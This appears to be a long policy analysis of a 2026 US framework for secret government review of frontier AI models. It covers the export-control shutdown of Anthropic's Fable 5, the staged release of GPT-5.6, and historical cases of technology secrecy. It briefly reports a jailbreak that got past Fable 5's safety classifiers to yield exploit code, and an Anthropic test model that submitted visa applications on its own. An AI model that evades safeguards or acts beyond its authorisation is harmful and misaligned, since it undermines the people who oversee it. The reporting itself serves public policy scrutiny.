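Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirements on use may be the most important. The order does not settle whether the NSA can only measure a model during the 30 days or can also have it search foreign networks for weaknesses, so the answer would have to be in the framework or in separate agreements with the companies.

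### Trusted partners, licences and open weights

Developers and the government are to jointly select the trusted partners who receive covered models early. The stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 3 contains no other criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for settling disagreements between companies and officials. A hospital or small software firm that wants early access has no right to apply or to be told why it was turned down, and officials need not publish the names of the partners they choose.

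Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. This limits what officials can do under that section, but not their powers under other laws, such as export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress calls this a stark contradiction of the order. The decision weakened the order's political promise, but the legal text never covered export controls.

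Surprisingly, section 3 does not tell officials what to do if the tests reveal a serious danger. It gives them no power to delay a release, no standard for deciding that a model is safe enough, and no deadline for telling a company whether its model is covered. A company could take part for 30 days and release the model to its partners the next day, even if the NSA objected. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company could not sue under it over a designation it considered unfair.

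The order doesn't mention open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and nothing in it excludes them. The threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of who made it or how they distribute it, so the NSA could designate an open-weight model, including a Chinese one. The bar on mandatory licensing covers publication as well as other kinds of release, so it protects developers of open-weight models as much as other developers.

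The review fits open-weight models badly. A developer who publishes weights may have no trusted partner stage, which leaves no obvious date from which to count back 30 days. Testing a model after its weights are published is also too late to prevent its release. The unpublished framework may address these problems or exempt open-weight models, but the order provides no evidence of an exemption.

The Congressional Research Service also warns that a major developer might decline to take part, that the criteria might cover too few models, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Companies that do take part may face detailed questions about how they designed and trained a model and what happened when testers attacked it. The government would then hold sensitive details from several companies in its systems, making them an attractive target for spies and criminals.

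### The companion memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers the military and intelligence agencies' own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs them to cooperate with companies so that national security staff can widely use the most advanced models. The models they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must operate within the law.

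In May the Pentagon had already announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Goargula AI News (2026), an unsigned digest, adds that the memorandum calls for high-security computing facilities, quick adoption of models from several vendors, and updated Pentagon guidance on autonomous weapons.

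NSPM-11 gives additional duties to some of the officials involved in the review. The NSA director decides which models need scrutiny under the order. The memorandum also requires the director to help the military and intelligence agencies get such models, and to work with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to help companies protect their data centres and technology. That work can include joint testing and research. A company may therefore deal with the NSA as a reviewer, a customer and a security adviser at the same time, and the public cannot see whether a concession in one of these dealings affected another.

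The digest also describes an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts. It could bring in some of the people the review leaves out, but the agencies would presumably choose its members, and any who worked on classified material could not discuss it with outside colleagues.

### A finished framework that stayed private

On Monday 3 August, two days after the order's deadline, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final. The official gave CBS News no details but said the White House would discuss it with industry partners the next day. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, this was a staff-level meeting, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. The White House would not say who else had seen the framework or when companies would begin using it.

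Constantin also reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, so classification can't be the reason the public isn't allowed to read it. The White House could publish who applies for review, how long each stage takes and what companies must promise, and keep the thresholds in a classified annex.

Members of Congress also lacked information. Several senators wrote to the administration with questions about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced in September that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued to enforce a request for information.

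The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the document, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, has a clear position on the framework, but these are factual questions that reading the text could settle. The question about foreign governments affects Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview. If the institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", it may have to wait until the NSA's 30 days are over. If the framework's nondisclosure terms are strict, the institute might not be able to compare its results with the NSA's.

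Meanwhile CAISI, the civilian alternative, had largely stopped publishing its research. No company agreement guaranteed publication, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI had published only as a matter of practice, so officials could end publication without changing a rule or breaking a contract.

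### The administration's reasons and its critics

The White House explains why it wanted a review in its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It argues that more capable AI raises new cyber and national security problems, which the government and companies have to handle together. It says adversaries might steal American technology or attack critical systems. It also says officials should work with innovators without stifling them, and that they are "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

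These arguments support early access for the government and secrecy about the test tasks, but not withholding an unclassified procedure. The promise about winners and losers is a reason to publish the procedure, because officials who help choose trusted partners are deciding which firms get a powerful tool first, and other firms cannot check that the choice was fair.

Critics on the right worried mainly about giving the government a means of control. The James Madison Institute warned in May, before the order, that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power", however good the intentions behind it. The LessWrong commentary argues that the order prepares the infrastructure for licensing and calls it "egregious" to classify how a supposedly voluntary system works. It argues that the companies' own employees are among those with a right to know.

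The Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion from the left, but it is mainly worried about Trump. Without public rules, it argues, the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center presents both cases as hypothetical and has no evidence that either happened. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and asks Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

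Its claim that the framework is already a licensing system in disguise rests on the export controls against Anthropic and on OpenAI's decision, at the government's request, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Both happened in June, before the framework was final. They are good evidence that companies find it hard to refuse this government, but they reveal little about the framework's terms. If those terms are as lenient as the order suggests, the government could most easily rebut the claim by publishing them.

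Lawyers disagree about what is wrong with the order. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that it relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rule-making and accountability. The text partly supports him, since it cites only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws" and no particular statute. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the order useful scaffolding for regulation but objects that Trump did not make it mandatory. A mandatory system would need a firmer legal basis, and an agency writing binding rules would probably have to publish a draft and take comments, so making the review compulsory could also make it more open.

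### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump hosted the heads of the AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the force will put the accord into practice with six frontier developers.

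Jay Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Bessent's department is one of the three that designed the framework. None of the six comes from the Commerce Department.

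In his new role, Clayton leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An intelligence director normally has little to do with these subjects, and his office is used to working in secret. Ferguson's presence may offset this secrecy a little, since his commission often asks for public comment and announces its cases.

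*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), this began a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for the force to settle how the government should handle the technology. The force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last two go beyond the June order's narrow focus on hacking. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg.

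Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, security breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They named no penalty in that warning, and the accord is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding". Like the framework, the force thus relies on a mixture of voluntary promises and implied threats.

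Daws reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. A statute requires that body to file proposed rule changes with the commission, and requires the commission to publish them for comment. An AI body founded on a voluntary accord would have no such duties unless Congress or the accord imposed them, and FOIA would not normally cover its records.

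Trump promised that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups and others outside government. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, but that safety, security and public trust will require collaboration with the main stakeholders. Support from a former NSA official suggests that wider consultation can be compatible with the agency's work. By mid-October the force had issued its warning to companies and the White House had described the first meeting, but neither was a request for public comment.

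### What is known, reported and undisclosed

The last column gives the position in mid-October 2026.

| Subject | Known from official texts or statements | Reported by the press or outside analysts | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and threshold | They concern advanced cyber capabilities, and the benchmarking process is classified | The thresholds are classified too (Constantin) | The tasks, the scoring and the cut-off |
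| Designation | The NSA director decides after consulting other offices | Outsiders do not know which models the framework covers (Conner) | The list of covered models and the reasons for each designation |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Many accounts wrongly count the 30 days from public release | What the NSA may do with a model during that time |
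| Trusted partners | Developers and officials select them together | Critics fear political favouritism but cite no proven case | The criteria for selection |
| The framework | It is voluntary and was final by 3 August | It is unclassified, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft (Constantin) | The text, its other readers and its starting date |
| Open-weight models | The order neither mentions nor excludes them | | Whether the framework treats them differently |
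| Foreign governments | Section 3 does not mention them | Conner asks whether companies may still share models with them | The answer |
| CAISI | Commerce helps to design the process but has no guaranteed say in designation | CAISI stopped publishing research, with at least one exception | How many of its assessments remain unpublished |
| Super Intelligence Force | Clayton leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff | It has 120 days and has commissioned a report on AI risk (Stan) | How it will consult the public and whether it will publish the report |

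## What happened when the government held back particular models?

The review framework is unpublished, but the companies have described what officials asked of them before the framework was finished. Between April and July 2026, the government objected to wider access to one Anthropic model, forced two others off the market, and persuaded OpenAI to delay a general release. Only one of these actions is known to have involved a formal legal order.

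### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted the first of these models itself. On 7 April it announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia were among the first, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026). Anthropic said a public release would endanger critical infrastructure. Developers had limited releases before. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites OpenAI's 2019 decision to release GPT-2 in stages because people might use it for disinformation.

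By late April about 50 organisations, including the NSA, had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 more, and the White House told the company it opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 29 April, and Bloomberg also reported it, citing an official who would not be named, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

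Officials worried about security and compute. David Sacks and others believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Presumably they feared that 70 new users would slow the service for agencies already relying on it. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Outsiders had no means of checking the capacity of Anthropic's own data centres.

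Officials are not known to have backed their objection with a legal order, but Anthropic had reasons to avoid another fight. Earlier in the year, its talks with the Pentagon over classified uses of its models had collapsed, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Its relations with the White House had only just begun to improve. Anthropic described its talks about adding organisations as "collaborative", and it announced wider access to Mythos on 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order. It is unclear whether officials had dropped their objection by then or received something in return.

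### The order against Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had helped Anthropic test those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one trick that unlocks a wide range of hacking help, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

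Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way round the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it on Friday 12 June, and the president agreed there was a problem, according to PBS. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not confirm or deny to a House committee that Jassy had complained. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, S&P Global (2026) reported.

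The administration apparently tried persuasion first. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays Sacks's account that officials asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get a pause. Anthropic's public statements on the episode do not mention such a request.

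At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and this included its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the court filing that opened its lawsuit over the framework. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

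Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company complied with the order but called the matter a misunderstanding. It announced the order the same evening, and Bloomberg published the letter itself on 16 June.

### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement applies at once, without a published draft or public comment. No interagency review took place. Kessler told the committee that such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

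Commerce had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners in general. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

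The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable 5. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's machines. Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could still argue that this use is an export because a foreign rival might copy much of the model's ability through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay replies that engineers can also, with enough work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

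Rozenshtein is a little less critical of the government and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technical information if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. But he doubts that this would justify banning all foreign use. He also notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

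Members of Congress raised the same issue in a letter of 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), which called the order an apparently significant new use of export control powers. The company Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June. Such plaintiffs start at a disadvantage because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including that law's provisions for court review. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the suit.

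### What the negotiations achieved

The controls ended in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, but he did not extend these exemptions to Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as writing that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, though he did not elaborate. Protect Democracy's complaint states that nobody has made public which organisations were on the list or how officials chose them.

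Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some accounts therefore count 18 days, up to the end of the controls, while others count 19, up to the day customers got the model back. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick said on X that the government had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing them and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

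Anthropic made more specific promises in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It would give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also assign staff to work with the testers, supply compute for government research and share its threat reports before publishing them. Anthropic had thus agreed to much of what the voluntary framework was meant to secure, about five weeks before officials finished it and while under threat of renewed controls.

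The technical result was a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

The gain in security was probably small. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government's own civilian testers had little objection to the version that Commerce took off the market. All of these test results come from Anthropic, whose product was in dispute, but other laboratories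 could check most of them if they had Amazon's report.

Anthropic's account changed in one respect. It first described the discovery of a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, then acknowledged in a second statement that Fable 5 had, in one case, also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Sacks had spoken of the "operability of a cyber weapon", which seems a considerable exaggeration, since every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, but officials were reacting to more than a model that fixes bugs.

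A common scale for rating jailbreaks may be a more useful result of the dispute. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker must still do, and how easily someone could discover it. The two sides had no agreed scale on 12 June. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure.

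### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration since before the order against Anthropic. The White House offices for cyber security and science policy asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it, in Axios' words. An unnamed source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

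OpenAI's own results partly support that description. Sol, the strongest version of GPT‑5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a hacking test called ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. Sol also found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI published these results in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) on 26 June, as it released the model to around 20 companies.

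In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that it was limiting access at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. It objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, because users, developers and cyber defenders would go without the best tools. Fortune (2026) noted that the company described its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Altman had gone further in a memo to staff, quoted by Quartz (2026), writing that the government was approving access "customer by customer". No published document shows whether OpenAI only told officials who the customers were or needed approval for each one.

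CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given the company a green light, and OpenAI opened the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the phrase in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. This was probably correct as a description of the law, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo or with Lutnick's reported wish for every relevant agency's approval.

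### The report of rejected models

On 6 December VandeHei claimed more broadly that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name a model, company, date or source. He may have meant models the public already knew about, since officials had pulled back or limited Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the three versions of GPT-5.6. But he made the claim straight after describing the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models, and he added that the administration keeps this heavier regulation "under wraps", which suggests that he had other cases in mind.

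Within two days, the NSA said that it was not slowing AI and disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause research on encryption (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Taken at face value, this contradicts VandeHei's statement that the agency occasionally slows unreleased models. It leaves open whether someone else in the administration rejected any, since Commerce issued the only known order and two White House offices made the request to OpenAI.

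The agency has also disclosed little to help outsiders judge between the two accounts. In August its deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models but, as Defense One reported, did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary tests. For now, the claim of secret rejections rests on one journalist's unattributed report. A company whose model was rejected could confirm it, but might have signed an agreement not to disclose it.

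| Case | Order or request | Public or private | Reasons given | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access to Mythos Preview, April to June | Informal objection | Private until the press reported it | Security and compute, through unnamed officials | None known apart from further talks |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June | Legal order under export control law | Private letter, which Anthropic announced the same evening | None specific in the letter; verbal evidence of a jailbreak | A licence application, or a lawsuit with limited court review |
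| GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July | Informal request | Private talks, which OpenAI partly disclosed | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source | None known, as there was no formal decision to appeal |
| Several unnamed models (VandeHei) | Unknown | Private | Unknown | Unknown |

### Why a voluntary request can bind a company

A company can refuse a request, but it has to consider what officials might do next. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused one in June and soon received an order backed by criminal penalties. Two weeks later, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. It had just seen what could follow a refusal, though it may have had other reasons for agreeing. It presented the limited preview as the best route to a wide release within weeks.

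In July, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

The government is also a large customer, so it can reward companies that cooperate as well as punish those that refuse. RUSI argues that giving the government early access can help a company win contracts and keep competitors out. Without a common standard, each developer negotiates alone, and a developer that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply chain risk has little leverage. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives enormous power to the agency that negotiates the contract.

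American lawyers often call informal pressure of this kind jawboning, and courts can sometimes review it even when there is no formal order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had written to book distributors listing titles it found objectionable. It could not ban a book, but it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited distributors to ask what they had done. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. That precedent protects speech, and courts have not settled how far it would cover the release of an AI model. A challenge also requires somebody willing to sue. In *Bantam Books* the publishers sued, but the distributor had quietly complied, and a developer that wants its next model out on time would probably do the same.

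### Customers, defenders and allies

Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 lost it without warning and had no part in the talks about its return. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that many contracts don't cover an 18-day stoppage, which is longer than the brief outages for which suppliers usually give credits but shorter than the long ones that let a customer leave. The lawyers advise companies to write government shutdowns into their contracts and to be ready to switch to another model. De Mooy makes the same point about universities, health systems and banks, which now depend on a supplier that the government can switch off without published criteria.

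The order also hurt people it was presumably meant to help. Two people told Defense One (2026) that some NSA analysts had learned they would lose access to Mythos, though the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions. Cyber defenders outside government complained that foreign hackers would not give up comparable tools. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, called the action "closer to China than what I recognize as the United States" in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Foreign customers learned that they could lose a leading American model overnight, and RUSI expects some governments to turn to their own models or to open-weight Chinese ones.

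The limited release of GPT-5.6 did less damage because nobody lost a model they were already using, but it gave about 20 companies access 13 days before everyone else.

### The case for intervening

Officials had to judge Amazon's report quickly. A temporary shutdown is costly but reversible, while the damage from an attack on a hospital or power grid may be irreversible. Amazon was also a credible source because it was a major investor in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, so it stood to lose if the model failed, although it had its own products to sell.

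Anthropic accepts much of the principle but objected to the evidence and the procedure. It withheld Mythos Preview for similar reasons, and on the night of the shutdown it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

The request to OpenAI is easier to defend than the order against Anthropic. Officials acted before the general release, CAISI could test the model with the company's engineers available, and the delay lasted less than two weeks. The results of the extra tests are unknown, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay prevented any harm or only reassured the officials who asked for it.

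CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, objects that officials withdrew Fable 5 even though the American and British governments had both reviewed it before its launch. Officials also left comparable models alone. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on them, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. This gave Anthropic's supporters grounds to suspect that officials acted out of spite, though it does not prove that they did.

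Restricting a single company also does little to stop attackers who can go elsewhere. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) raised the prospect of a government speed limit on American developers that Chinese developers would not face. The August framework may have the same weakness, since Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) cites an Axios report that the White House left open models out of it. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same exploit code from Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest models, which stayed on sale throughout.

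## What did secrecy do to earlier decisions about dangerous technology?

Most of the record of the 2026 interventions is still closed, so outsiders can't judge how well officials chose. Older decisions are easier to check because enough documents have come out to show who took part in each one and where they went wrong. American officials and their advisers acted wholly or partly in secret on the hydrogen bomb, a national encryption standard, a chip designed to let police listen to encrypted calls, and two scientific papers on bird flu.

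### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In response, the physicist Edward Teller and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos urged the government to speed up work on a much more powerful weapon called the Super. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, until its atoms fused. Designers could make the explosion larger by adding more deuterium.

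The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of developing nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war, chaired the committee, and eight of its nine members met over two days in October. They were insiders who received briefings from the State Department, the AEC's intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

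None of the eight members endorsed a high-priority programme to build the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that only building and testing a design would show whether it worked, though it put the chance of success within five years at better than even. Six members wanted the United States to promise never to build the weapon, which they feared could become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply to a Soviet Super. The Nobel laureates Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly, but wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise.

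The committee also wanted the public to hear about the choice, so it asked the AEC to declassify enough for a statement on the weapon's fuel, destructive power and lack of civilian use. The statement would leave out how to ignite the weapon and the role of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that helps start the reaction. Some of the best-informed people in the country thus believed that the government could explain the decision while keeping the design secret.

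Truman did not take this advice. The AEC's commissioners had told him in a memo, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not finally settle the question themselves. He turned to a committee of three: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal. After they reported, Truman (1950) announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* on 31 January that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including "the so-called hydrogen or superbomb". The same day, he wrote to Lilienthal ordering that no further official information be released without his approval. Scientists outside government could respond only after the decision. On 5 February the council of the Federation of American Scientists, or FAS, called for a new high-level commission to rethink atomic policy.

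Calculations in 1950 then undermined the design, as the physicist Hans Bethe recorded in a secret memo, *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952). The Los Alamos mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, working with one assistant apart from the main effort, found that the Super would need far more tritium than Teller had estimated. That summer, Fermi and Ulam calculated that a reaction in pure deuterium would probably not sustain itself. According to Bethe, the work of 1950 showed that "every important point" of the 1946 programme had been wrong.

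A workable idea came only in February 1951, when Ulam proposed a two-stage bomb that would compress its fuel, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super*. Teller developed the idea further. When the General Advisory Committee discussed it that June with the AEC and Los Alamos staff, those present unanimously favoured going ahead, and the United States tested the new design in November 1952. The committee had correctly forecast success within five years, although nobody had this design in mind at the time.

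Outsiders probably would not have found the technical mistake, because the insiders who found it used data that nobody else had. One of those insiders, Fermi, had already opposed the programme. Truman lacked time more than expertise, since the decisive calculations came only months after his decision. Outsiders could have contributed more to the political and moral questions, such as whether to propose a mutual ban to Moscow first, or whether Americans wanted a weapon whose main use would be to destroy whole cities.

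Secrecy protected less than officials hoped. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, gave Moscow information about the 1946 design for the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. Soviet scientists therefore knew more about the Super than American voters did. That design proved unworkable, and the physicist Hans Bethe thought the information must have misled Soviet scientists too. The most important secret was the 1951 idea that made the bomb workable, which did not yet exist when Truman decided in 1950 to pursue the bomb.

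Secrecy also distorted the later debate over the hydrogen bomb, because the best evidence against a public accusation stayed classified for decades. In 1954 the AEC revoked Oppenheimer's clearance, after charges that included his opposition to the bomb. The same year, two journalists published a book blaming him and Los Alamos for delaying it. Bethe wrote a rebuttal, but the government did not declassify it until shortly before its publication in 1982, as he explained in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*. Part of his 1952 memo came out, but only after a FOIA request, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

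The government released nearly all of the committee's report in 1974. Herbert York, the first director of the country's second weapons laboratory, reviewed it in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and judged that the committee had been basically correct. His verdict is open to dispute, because the Soviet Union had started its own high-priority programme at about the same time and American restraint alone would probably not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb. But the report shows that people who understood the weapon contested Truman's choice far more than the public could have known in 1950.

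### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. The government adopted the result in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for unclassified data. DES scrambles a message in 64-bit blocks over 16 rounds, using a secret 56-bit key. In each round the message passes through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The rest of the cipher is simple enough to undo with algebra, so its strength depends heavily on the contents of these tables.

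IBM's designers and the NSA were both part of the process. The NSA gave one of the designers, Walter Tuchman, a clearance and worked with him on the design. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons behind it. Many outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness, or "trap door", in the S-boxes that would let it read everyone's messages.

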